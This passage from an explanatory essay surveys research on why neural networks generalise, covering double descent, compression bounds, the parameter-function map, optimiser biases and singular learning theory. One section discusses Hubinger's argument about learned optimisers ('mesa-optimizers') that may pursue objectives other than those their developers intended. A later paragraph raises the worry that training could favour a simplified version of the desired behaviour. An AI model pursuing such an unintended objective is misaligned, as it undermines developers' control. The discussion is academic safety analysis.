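Models other than neural networks can also fit noise and still generalise. Wilson and Izmailov repeated the experiment with the flexible but simplicity-biased Gaussian process described earlier. With random labels it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 10.4% on the test images. With true labels it reached 54.3% on the test images but fitted only 72.8% of the training set, so the parallel with neural networks is imperfect. However, Zhang and colleagues had obtained almost the same test accuracy, 54%, from a closely related method that fitted every true label exactly. Their test accuracy rose to 83% when they first passed the images through random, untrained convolutional filters.

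Wilson and Izmailov also used a two-class version of the task to compute the evidence, the probability that the prior gives to a dataset. The evidence fell as the share of random labels grew. The Gaussian process can represent noise but gives it a low prior probability, so its power and its inductive bias can be measured separately.

### Poisoned networks

Large networks might generalise well because they contain few bad solutions, or because the bad ones lie far from where training begins. A group around Tom Goldstein at the University of Maryland went looking for them. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the loss, the quantity that training reduces, by adding a second term:

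loss = (1 − β) × (loss for wrong answers on the training set) + β × (loss for right answers on extra examples).

The extra examples come from the same source as the training set. A network that reduces both terms to zero classifies the training set correctly but misclassifies most new data.

On a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on test data. The researchers saved the weights at every tenth pass through the training data and started poisoned training from each saved set. Every time, they found nearby weights that fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing scores 50%. They then trained two 18-layer networks on photographs of house numbers, starting from the same weights. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but ordinary training gave 97.1% accuracy on test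 images and poisoned training gave 28.2%.

The network can therefore represent the bad solutions, so its good generalisation can't be due to an inability to do so. Some of these solutions are close to the path that training takes, but ordinary training doesn't reach them. Finding one required a loss designed for the purpose.

A model without a suitable preference among the solutions that fit its training data generalises less well. Huang and colleagues compared a network of 269,722 weights with a linear model of 298,369, whose features were pixel values and products of pairs of pixels. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training set perfectly, but the network classified 92% of test images correctly and the linear model 49%. They also trained another network with 13 different optimisers, and it did far better than the linear model with every one. They attribute the difference largely to good solutions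 occupying a much greater volume of the space of weights than bad ones.

### One polynomial for a line and for noise

Wilson reproduces the same behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150. The method is the one described earlier for degree 15, a penalty that grows with the power of x, but the setting now requires a close fit:

loss = (squared error) / 2σ² + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1.

When σ is very small, any misfit greatly increases the loss, so the polynomial has to pass almost exactly through the points. The penalty only determines which of the many such curves is chosen.

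For example, suppose γ is 10 and the data are three points on the line y = x, at x = −1, 0 and 1. The curves x, x³ and x⁵ all pass through them, with penalties of 10, 1,000 and 100,000. The exact fit with the lowest penalty is a mixture of odd powers, 0.99x + 0.0099x³ + …, with a penalty of 9.9. At x = 0.5 it gives 0.496, where the line gives 0.5. The fitted polynomial is almost a straight line, even though it has 151 coefficients and only three points to fit.

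If the three values are instead 1, −1 and 1, no straight line fits them. The exact fit with the smallest penalty is close to 2x² − 1. Its penalty is 397, which is 40 times the previous one but still far less than the loss from missing the points when σ is small enough. The polynomial can also fit more points with random values, but this requires higher powers and larger penalties.

### A guarantee for a large network

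The bound in the previous section, which replaces the size of the hypothesis set with a prior, gives useful numbers for real networks. To apply it, researchers train a network, measure its error on the training set and the size of its compressed file, and put both figures into the bound. Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used this method in 2022 to show that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability.

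In the simple form of the bound, with 50,000 examples and no training errors, an error limit of 16.6% requires compressing the network to only about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. Lotfi and colleagues achieved this by confining the weights to a space with far fewer dimensions, and their guarantee covers the network constrained in this way. In response to the criticism that this is unrealistic, Wilson says that such networks often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that later bounds, for language models with billions of parameters, don't need this constraint.

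### Double descent

Double descent is the best-known evidence against the view that a more powerful learner, even one that generalises well, might have weaker preferences. The intuition behind that view is that a fixed amount of prior probability spreads more thinly over a larger set. In double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises to a peak at about the size where the model can just fit the training data exactly, then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made the curve famous in 2019, though Wilson traces it to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989.

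The simplest case is linear regression, in which a model multiplies each of d features by a weight and adds up the results. With n training examples, a perfect fit means

Xw = y,

where each row of X holds the features of one example, w holds the weights and y the correct answers. When d is greater than n, infinitely many settings of w usually satisfy this equation. Zhang and colleagues show which one training picks. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes w only by adding multiples of the training examples. If it starts from zero, it must end at a combination of the rows of X. Any other exact solution has the form w + v, where Xv = 0. That makes v perpendicular to every row of X, and so to w, which means that

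‖w + v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v‖².

Every other solution is therefore longer than w. Training ends at the exact solution with the smallest weights, the minimum-norm solution, even though the loss doesn't penalise large weights.

Wilson's linear example uses features that each equal the target plus independent noise, like a row of cheap thermometers. Suppose the target and each thermometer's error are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are 20 training examples. For up to 18 thermometers, the expected squared error on a new example is 19 / ((d + 1)(19 − d)). The last column of the table gives the error with the best possible weights, 1/(d + 1):

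| Thermometers (d) | Expected error of the trained model | Error with the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 20 | infinite | 0.05 |
| 100 | about 0.015 | 0.01 |

The first few thermometers help because their errors partly cancel. As d approaches 20, the model has barely enough freedom to fit all 20 examples exactly, and at 20 only one setting of the weights does so. That setting has to fit the noise too, which can require very large weights, and these magnify the errors in the next reading. The preference for small weights doesn't help here because no other setting fits the examples exactly.

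With more than 20 thermometers, there is again a choice of weights. Adding a thermometer never forces the weights to grow, because the old solution still works if the new thermometer gets a weight of zero. With 100 thermometers, the minimum-norm solution gives each a small weight, and their errors largely average out. Some of the improvement comes from the extra information in the new readings, but the last column falls steadily throughout, so the peak is due to the way the weights were chosen.

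However, solutions with smaller weights do not always generalise better. When Zhang and colleagues fitted MNIST exactly with a minimum-norm method, the solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they preprocessed the images with a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the test error fell to 0.6%. The norm can only be used to rank solutions that use the same features.

The peak also depends on the learner. Wilson and Izmailov found double descent when they trained networks of increasing width in the usual way on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. The effect was especially strong when they shuffled 20% of the labels. When they averaged the predictions of many separately trained networks, the peak disappeared and error fell steadily with width. In 2023, Alicia Curth and colleagues argued that for several of the other methods in Belkin's study, a better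 count of the parameters in use turns the curve back into the classical U. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this criticism does not address deep networks.

### Larger models with stronger preferences

Direct measurements of trained networks also count against the idea that power dilutes preference. One such measure is effective dimensionality,

N = Σ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α),

where each λᵢ is the curvature of the training loss in one direction of weight space and α is a constant. A direction in which the loss rises steeply adds nearly 1 to the total, and a flat direction adds almost nothing. N is thus roughly the number of weights that the data have pinned down. According to Wilson, Wesley Maddox and colleagues found in 2020 that larger networks had a lower N after training than smaller ones, once both were big enough to fit the data.

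Wilson reports the same pattern for compression, where models with more parameters can take up less memory after training than models with fewer. Goldblum and colleagues found that larger language models generate sequences with shorter descriptions, and some recent error bounds become tighter as models grow. Wilson calls the reason an open question, but a larger network can have both a bigger hypothesis set and a stronger preference among those hypotheses.

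In image recognition, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so if an object moves, the network's internal response should move with it. This property, called translation equivariance, is a restriction built into the architecture. Vision transformers don't have that restriction and can represent functions that treat each part of an image differently. Yet Nate Gruver and colleagues found in 2023 that vision transformers can be more translation-equivariant after training than convolutional networks, the opposite of what their architectures would suggest. Convolutional networks aren't perfectly equivariant because they sample their images coarsely at several stages, and small shifts then change the result. The transformers' equivariance after training reflects what they learned from images as well as their bias before training.

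Marc Finzi and colleagues tested the weaker kind of bias in 2021. They biased networks towards a symmetry, such as giving the same output however a molecule is rotated, without enforcing it. These networks often did as well as networks with the symmetry built in when the symmetry was exact, and much better when it was only approximate or absent.

It is misleading to rank architectures by how much bias they have, with plain networks at one end, convolutional networks at the other and transformers somewhere between, because the ranking doesn't show which biases each one has. A convolutional network differs from a plain one in two ways. Each unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood, and all positions share the same weights. An architecture could have either property without the other. For text, where related words may be far apart but a word means much the same wherever it occurs, restricting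 units to nearby words would probably hurt and sharing weights would probably help. The effect of removing a bias therefore depends on which bias it is and on the task.

### Does generalisation theory need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues ended their 2016 paper by arguing that nobody had yet found "a precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple". *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) maintained that position and proposed a test for any measure meant to explain generalisation. The test is to compute the measure for a network trained on real labels and for one trained on random labels. The measure fails if the two values are the same.

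Wilson accepts the test but rejects the conclusion, writing that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". VC dimension and Rademacher complexity fail the test, but bounds that use a prior pass it. In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained an informative PAC-Bayes bound for networks trained on the true MNIST labels and an uninformative one for networks trained on random labels. A huge model can also be simple by a precise measure, its compressed size. Wilson complains that the 2021 paper has only one sentence on PAC-Bayes, though the theory was by then over twenty years old.

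Wilson is right that such a measure exists. But a bound calculated from a finished network shows only that the network generalises, not why training produced a compressible one. The bound is also weak for networks that have memorised noise. Suppose each CIFAR-10 label has a 20% chance of being replaced by a random class. Any description of a network that reproduces all 50,000 labels then needs, on average, at least 62,000 bits for the noise alone, so the simple bound can't guarantee an error below 66%. The lowest achievable error on such data is 18%. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised mixtures of this kind and still learned the remaining pattern, which the bound gives little reason to expect.

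Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a different objection to Wilson's side. Classical theory has theorems that connect the simplicity of a whole class of models to generalisation. The newer explanations appeal to the simplicity of the single model that training selects, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. They recognise that compression bounds apply to single models, but argue that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem rather than a result of the theory. Calling the preferred models "simple" then makes this assumption look like an application of Occam's razor.

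The contrast seems less sharp than they suggest. A bound for a small class is also useful only if some hypothesis in the class fits the data, and no theorem guarantees that either. In both cases, the mathematics limits the gap between training error and test error, but good performance also depends on the favoured hypotheses suiting the problem. Their objection is stronger against the claim that a preference for simplicity explains success in general. That claim requires explaining why real data suit the particular preference networks have, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider the debate about it far from settled.

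Neither side defends the inference from many bad solutions to bad generalisation, which classical theory never implied in the first place.

### From double descent to learned optimisers

Double descent soon entered arguments about AI safety. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Evan Hubinger (2019) used it to argue that inductive bias will still matter as models and datasets grow. The opposing view has some basis, because enough data will overwhelm any prior that gives the truth some weight, but Hubinger replied that it overlooks the growth of the models. Past the point of perfect fit, a larger model can't improve by fitting the training data better, so any improvement must come from the preference among solutions that fit.

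Hubinger then argued that if that preference is roughly for simplicity, larger models that fit the data perfectly must be simpler than smaller ones that do. He was concerned with learned optimisers, or "mesa-optimizers", trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, possibly not the one their developers intended. He regarded them as simple, compressed policies, so in his view the pressure towards simplicity that might produce them would not weaken as models grow.

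Wilson's later evidence on compression supports the middle step of this argument, that larger trained models can be simpler. Hubinger doubted that they had shorter descriptions in the strict sense, because their weights contain a lot of noise, and spoke instead of their "essential complexity". The last step is weaker. John Maxwell pointed out in a comment on the post that "simple" can mean smooth or can mean short to describe, and that a tall square wave has a short description but is not smooth. Training might favour smooth functions, while the case for learned optimisers depends on short descriptions. Even if learned optimisers and the products of training are all compressible, it doesn't follow that the two groups overlap.

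Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that double descent occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones. Another commenter noted that double descent disappears if training stops when performance on held-out data stops improving, which is common practice. Shah found the conclusion that larger models are simpler odd enough to be a reason for doubting double descent. Shah did agree that, for a fixed dataset, inductive bias should matter more as models grow, because the learner must then use the same data to choose one solution from a larger set.

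Shah also expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit all their training data, so what happens past the point of perfect fit would hardly matter for them. This was a reasonable forecast, since Wilson observes that large language models are in many cases not overparametrised. Shah didn't think this ruled out learned optimisers, because humans are "underparameterized" in the same sense and still pursue goals by searching for ways to reach them. Shah argued that the case for expecting learned optimisers should not depend on double descent.

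## Where a network's preferences come from

A neural network's preferences among functions come from how its weights produce functions, the optimiser that adjusts those weights, their starting values, and the data, including data from earlier training. The network contains no ranking of functions. The way weights produce functions is the least obvious source because it favours some functions before training begins.

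### Many settings, few functions

Consider a model with three switches, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on), whose product multiplies the input:

f(x) = s₁s₂s₃x.

The output equals the input if all three switches are on, and is always 0 otherwise. The eight settings therefore give only two functions, and seven of the eight settings give "always 0". Setting the switches by tossing coins would give "always 0" 87.5% of the time, even though it is only one of the two possible functions.

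The parameter–function map assigns a function to each setting of the parameters. Real weights vary continuously, so researchers measure the share of parameter space that yields a function instead of counting settings. They usually weight that share by the distribution from which the initial weights are drawn. The result, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes f. It is a prior over functions, and it can change while the set of functions stays the same. If each switch is on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the probability of "output equals input" rises from 12.5% to 72.9%. With ten switches instead of three, there are still only two functions, but just one setting gives "output equals input" and the other 1,023 give the second function.

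For many networks, the prior obeys a bound of the form

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the complexity of the function in bits, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. Strictly, K is the length of the shortest program for the function, as in Solomonoff's method, but researchers use a stand-in that they can compute. They write out the function's outputs for every input, in a fixed order, as a string of 0s and 1s, and measure how far a Lempel–Ziv algorithm, the kind used in zip files, can compress it.

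When a is 1, coding theory explains the bound. Anyone who knows the architecture could in principle work out P(f) for every function and assign shorter codes to more probable functions. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for f. A function with a probability of one in a thousand can therefore be described in about ten bits, plus a fixed number of bits to describe the architecture, so it can't be very complex. But it doesn't follow that simple functions are probable. A prior that gave every function equal weight would also satisfy the bound, so the strength of a network's preference has to be measured.

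### One architecture, two priors

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured the preference and then changed it without changing the architecture. Their task is a larger version of the eight-row example, with seven yes/no inputs, 128 rows and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. Their network has ten layers of 40 units and can represent all of these functions. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the total through an activation function, in this case tanh, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends.

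The researchers drew the initial weights from a bell curve and varied its standard deviation, σ, from 1 to 8. Large weights put a tanh network into a "chaotic" regime, in which a small difference between two inputs grows from layer to layer. They estimated the prior from 100 million random draws of the weights and found that the preference for simple functions weakened as σ increased.

They then trained networks on 64 of the rows until they made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any 64 rows, and a learner that picks one of these at random does no better than chance. Networks that started with σ = 1 generalised much better on simple targets than those that started with σ = 8, but both did badly on very complex targets. The σ = 1 networks typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned a more complex one.

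The σ = 8 prior is far from flat. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it makes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. This is still too weak, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If each function of complexity K has a probability of about 2^(−aK), then all the functions of that complexity together have

P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K).

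When a is 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. In his doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) gives a = 1 for the ordered regime and a < 1 for the chaotic one. If a is 0.8, a single function of complexity 20 is 2⁶⁴ times as likely as a single function of complexity 100, but the functions of complexity 100 are so much more numerous that, as a group, they are 65,536 times as likely. The probability of a level of complexity therefore depends on both the number of functions and the weight each one gets.

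Mingard and colleagues also varied power directly by discarding every learned function above a complexity limit and gradually raising that limit. Once the limit passed the target's complexity, the error of the learner with no preference grew in proportion to the limit. The error of the σ = 1 network hardly changed, because the network rarely learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

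Changing σ affects training as well as the prior, so the optimiser could have caused the difference between the networks. To check, the researchers predicted the results of training from the prior alone. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of the rows fits m random rows with probability (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied the average by P(K). The predicted spread of complexities matched the main features of the spread among trained networks for both values of σ, three targets and several training set sizes. The prior therefore accounts for most of the difference between two learners with the same power.

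The evidence on images is less direct, because these systems were too large for Mingard and colleagues to repeat the calculation that had predicted the results of training. They trained tanh networks on 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10, and test error rose with σ even though every network fitted its training set perfectly. On MNIST, the gap in test error between small and large σ narrowed when they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels, as one would expect from a preference for simplicity.

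### The parts that produce simplicity

Not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many architectures and measured the complexity of the resulting functions by how rapidly the output varies, the order of the polynomials needed to approximate it, and how well it compresses. The activation function made a large difference. ReLU, the common choice, outputs zero when a unit's total is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged. Virtually every random ReLU network computed a simple function, whatever its depth and however large its weights. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

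Other components shift the preference too. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, both push towards simplicity. Multiplying signals together, as a transformer's attention layers do, pushes towards complexity. A wider network can represent more functions, but width had no effect on the complexity of random networks.

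The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies, so slow and rapid variation were equally likely. With random weights, its output looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train the network, but the researchers found it practically useless, much like Learner A in the eight-row example.

### What the optimiser adds

In linear models, the optimiser's preference can be worked out exactly. Gradient descent from zero, as the account of double descent showed, ends at the exact solution with the smallest weights. But "smallest" has several meanings, and the optimiser determines which of them applies. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, the input (1, 2) with the correct answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it. Three methods that start from zero, and take small enough steps, reach different solutions:

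| Method | Final weights | Answer for the input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent: move each weight in proportion to its effect on the error | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Sign descent: move every weight by the same amount | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent: move only the weight with the largest effect | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

With the same model, data and starting point, gradient descent has minimised the sum of the squared weights, sign descent the largest weight, and coordinate descent the sum of the absolute weights. Adam, a popular optimiser for large networks, behaves like sign descent on its first step.

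Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved the corresponding result for classification in 2018. When a straight line can separate two classes, gradient descent on a linear model with the usual loss turns towards the maximum-margin solution, the line that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. The loss never quite reaches zero, and training can always reduce it by making the weights larger. An example's loss falls roughly as e^(−rd), where r is the length of the weight vector and d is the example's distance from the line. When r is 10, an example at distance 1 contributes about 22,000 times as much loss as one at distance 2, so the nearest examples end up determining where the line goes.

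These theorems suggest that gradient descent might be what makes networks generalise. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tested that idea by training networks without gradients. One of their methods, guess-and-check, draws random weights until a network fits the training data. According to *Neural Redshift*, networks found without gradients generalised well as often as those trained by gradient descent. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues got the same result with a different loss function, but not with their network that has no preference among frequencies. This suggests that the good generalisation comes from the parameter–function map.

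Guess-and-check works only on small problems, because the expected number of guesses is 1/P(S), where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits the training set S. The same quantity limits the error. Mingard and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound that amounts to

error ≲ ln(1/P(S)) / m

for m training examples. If one random network in a million fits 100 examples, the error is at most about 14%. If the labels are coin tosses, a typical set of 100 has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰, and the bound rises to about 69%, which is no use for yes/no answers. The network is equally powerful in both cases.

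In 2021, Mingard and others compared random sampling of weights with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Across several datasets and architectures, SGD reached each function, to a first approximation, as often as random sampling would. Mingard's thesis finds that this holds for wide networks but not for networks that substantially change their internal features during training. Mingard and colleagues therefore propose that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, and that the optimiser may help explain why some generalise better than others. They think much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimiser adds.

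It is still unclear why an optimiser that follows the slope of the loss should reach functions in proportion to their share of parameter space. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, propose that noise is responsible. Random batches perturb the weights, which makes the network more likely to end up where there are many suitable settings. In their theory, the changes to a function that noisy training comes to learn fastest are those that the most weight settings can produce. In ReLU networks these are the smooth changes. The effect grows with the noise and disappears when there is none.

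But noise can't be the whole explanation. *Neural Redshift* cites several studies in which gradient descent generalised as well as SGD even when each step used the full dataset and so had no batch noise. The theory of Zhang, Wu and colleagues also assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of the noise from ordinary batches.

### How long the starting point matters

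A prior over random networks is relevant only if training preserves some of it. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured how long one feature of the starting point, the scale of the initial weights, continues to affect the result. They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from 25 initial scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with ten runs for each. The results below are for batches of 128 images. The spread is the difference in test accuracy between the best and worst scales:

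| Training method | Spread in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 |
| AdamW, same learning rate | 4.7 |
| Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 |
| SGD, ten times the learning rate, with a weight penalty | 0.3 |
| SGD, standard well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

With SGD at a low learning rate, accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training data. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the spread.

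Das and colleagues argue that how long training takes to erase the effect of the initial weights depends on the total strength, added up over training, of everything that acts on the weights besides the slope of the loss. At learning rate η, a weight penalty of strength λ shrinks every weight by a fraction of about ηλ at each step. After many steps, the remaining share of the initial weights is about e^(−λΣη), where Ση is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the run with a spread of 0.3 points, this share is less than 1%. Without a penalty, this shrinkage doesn't occur, so extra passes at a low learning rate make little difference.

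These results don't show that standard training erases the preference for simple functions. The networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer, so multiplying a layer's weights by a constant hardly changes the function. The initial scale therefore probably affected the course of training more than the prior over functions, since a step of a given size changes the direction of large weights less. The standard recipe overcame this handicap and reached 94.2% accuracy.

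An experiment in *Neural Redshift* separates the effects of the starting point and the architecture in another way. It started gradient descent from weights that made a simplicity-biased network compute a complex function, and training still didn't lead to a complex solution. *Neural Redshift* concludes that the architecture favours simple functions both in random networks and during training, and that the solution's simplicity doesn't depend on starting from a simple function.

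### Why simple functions suit real data

Real datasets compress heavily, so a preference for simplicity tends to suit them. Goldblum and colleagues found that language models with random weights already tend to generate sequences with short descriptions. They argue that this match between models and data explains why a few architectures work well in so many fields.

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues looked for the source of that preference in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens (words or word pieces), with new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly simple, and they became simpler when the researchers changed the activation function to ReLU and more complex when they changed it to tanh or sine. The preference thus seems to come from the same components in transformers as in simpler networks.

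Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) suggest in *You Are What You Eat* that real data is simple because the processes that generate it often work like algorithms, and the most concise description of a process is often an algorithm too. Networks' preferences also match real data partly because researchers kept the components that worked on their data. *Neural Redshift* gives this as a likely reason why ReLU is popular.

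The data also determine how much simplicity a learner can afford. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a learner as a compressor that minimises

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Suppose the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and three rules are available:

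| Rule | L(p), bits | D(p), bits per photograph | Cheapest when N is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the background | 1,000 | 0.3 | below 45,000 |
| Look at the bird | 10,000 | 0.1 | 45,000 to 500,000 |
| Look at the bird and work out where the photograph was taken | 60,000 | 0 | above 500,000 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern follows from the formula. With more data, the learner first switches from relying on an unreliable shortcut to relying on the bird itself, and later to a rule that may fail in places the training photographs didn't cover. Marty and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits that had misleading colours and watermarks, and report that networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

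Data from earlier training act as a prior for later training. In Bayesian terms, the probabilities after a first dataset D₁ are the starting probabilities for a second, D₂:

P(h | D₁, D₂) ∝ P(D₂ | h) × P(h | D₁).

In the switch model, suppose earlier training has left two switches on and later training resets only the third at random. The probability of "output equals input" rises from one eighth to one half, although the model can still represent the same two functions.

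A large language model first learns to predict text (pretraining) and then trains further on a narrower task (fine-tuning). In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) cite the example of RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters. It could reach 90% of its full fine-tuned performance on a task when training adjusted only 200 numbers, each of which moved many weights at once. Pretraining had left a good solution within reach of very small changes. The relevant prior for fine-tuning is therefore the pretrained model's, which can't be found by studying random networks.

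### Volume and description length

Marty and colleagues count the cost of a hypothesis in bits of description. For neural networks, Bayesian theory leads to a different measure of complexity. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, deals with models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Its measure, the learning coefficient λ, describes how quickly the room around a solution disappears as the demand for accuracy increases. As *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) sets out, the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the solution's shrinks roughly as

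V(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

If the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, a model with N weights has λ = N/2, and the measure amounts to counting parameters. In neural networks, λ is usually smaller. Suppose the correct output is always 0, and compare two models with one weight each, f(x) = wx and f(x) = w³x. Both are correct at w = 0. The squared error grows as w² in the first and as w⁶ in the second, so λ is 1/2 and 1/6. To keep the error below one in a million, w must stay within 0.001 of zero in the first model but can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero in the second.

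For n examples, the Bayesian probability of the region around a solution w is given approximately by

−ln P(region) ≈ n × loss(w) + λ(w) ln n,

apart from a constant and smaller terms. With 10,000 examples and equal losses, the complexity term reduces the probability by a factor of 100 for the first model and by a factor of about 4.6 for the second, although both have one weight and compute the same function.

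*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) shows that the preference for a small λ can separate programs of the same length. It considers a computer that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program. A symbol normally adds up to 1/2 to λ, but if the program still gives the right answer after s misreadings of that symbol, it adds at most 1/(s + 2). The Bayesian learner can therefore favour the more error-tolerant of two equally long programs with the same outputs. A program can gain this tolerance by repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote. Nobody yet knows whether neural network training has this preference.

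Urdshals and colleagues later connected λ with description length, using a code that the architecture itself supplies. To describe a function in this code, one names a region of parameter space, which takes

log₂(total volume / volume of the region)

bits. In the switch model, "always 0" takes about 0.2 bits and "output equals input" takes 3. They proved that a code of this kind can describe n data points with an excess of about λ log n over the shortest possible length. They also tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with a higher estimated λ tended to be harder to compress. So λ does correspond to a description length, but a function that is short in the network's own code may be long in an ordinary programming language, and the reverse.

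This makes it easy to argue in a circle. If "simple" means "takes up a lot of parameter space", then random networks favour simple functions by definition. Zach Furman, who agrees that the parameter–function map strongly favours simple functions, warns against stating the claim as a tautology. Mingard and colleagues avoid the problem by calculating complexity from a function's outputs, without reference to the network.

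The formula also shows that a simple solution can be more probable than a more accurate one. If the simple solution's λ is lower by 50 and its loss is higher by 0.001 per example, it remains more probable until there are about 670,000 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training could similarly favour a simplified version of the behaviour that developers want from an AI system. However, they note that the theory describes Bayesian learning, and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the weights that are most probable under Bayesian learning.

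### When simplicity is the wrong preference

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for tasks on which networks would do better with a weaker preference for simplicity. They made the activation function learnable. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. The function could take almost any shape, including jagged ones.

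On image classification, the learned activation functions barely improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended near GELU, a smooth variant that is already popular. But when the same network had to output the digit in an MNIST image as a number instead of choosing among ten classes, the learned functions were clearly better and the resulting networks were more complex.

Tables of data gave a similar result. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Across 16 such datasets, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, but networks with learned activation functions did about as well as the trees. The best version applied a separate function to each column and produced the sharp boundaries typical of trees. Simple functions still worked better on some of the datasets.

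A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to rely on the wrong feature. The researchers joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half of the image predicted the label. The ReLU network relied entirely on the digits, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photographs were informative. With an activation function optimised for the photographs, the network relied on them more, but with enough training it again relied mainly on the digits.

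The largest gains came on arithmetic with remainders and related tasks. For adding numbers modulo 27, learned activation functions made training about ten times faster. A single function learned for 22 such tasks averaged 61.5% on a scale that reflects accuracy and speed of learning, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

Whether a function is simple also depends on the measure. Parity, which is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, takes one line of code. Mingard's thesis measures the complexity of a Boolean function by the length of the shortest formula that joins "and" clauses with "or". By that measure parity is as complex as a function can be, since with seven inputs it needs 64 clauses that each mention all seven. In the simplified networks that Mingard studies, this formula length corresponds to the smallest weights that can produce the function, and penalising large weights strengthens the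 preference for short formulas. Such a network can therefore generalise badly on parity even though it favours simple functions.

A single scale of complexity does not capture all of a network's preferences. On a dataset of house numbers, Teney, Jiang and colleagues found that networks with ReLU activations and networks with learned activation functions reached different accuracies at the same level of complexity.

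## Functions a network can represent but does not learn

A learner can learn a function only if it can represent it, but being able to represent the function doesn't guarantee that it will learn it. Theorems showing that neural networks can represent almost anything therefore don't show that a network will learn the right function.

The universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and Kurt Hornik's group published in 1989, show that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can match any continuous function to within any margin of error across a bounded range of inputs. Other theorems concern Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a computer program can. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and update an internal state after each, are Turing complete if their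 numbers have unlimited precision. Transformers, the architecture behind large language models, are also Turing complete if they can write out as many intermediate steps as the computation requires.

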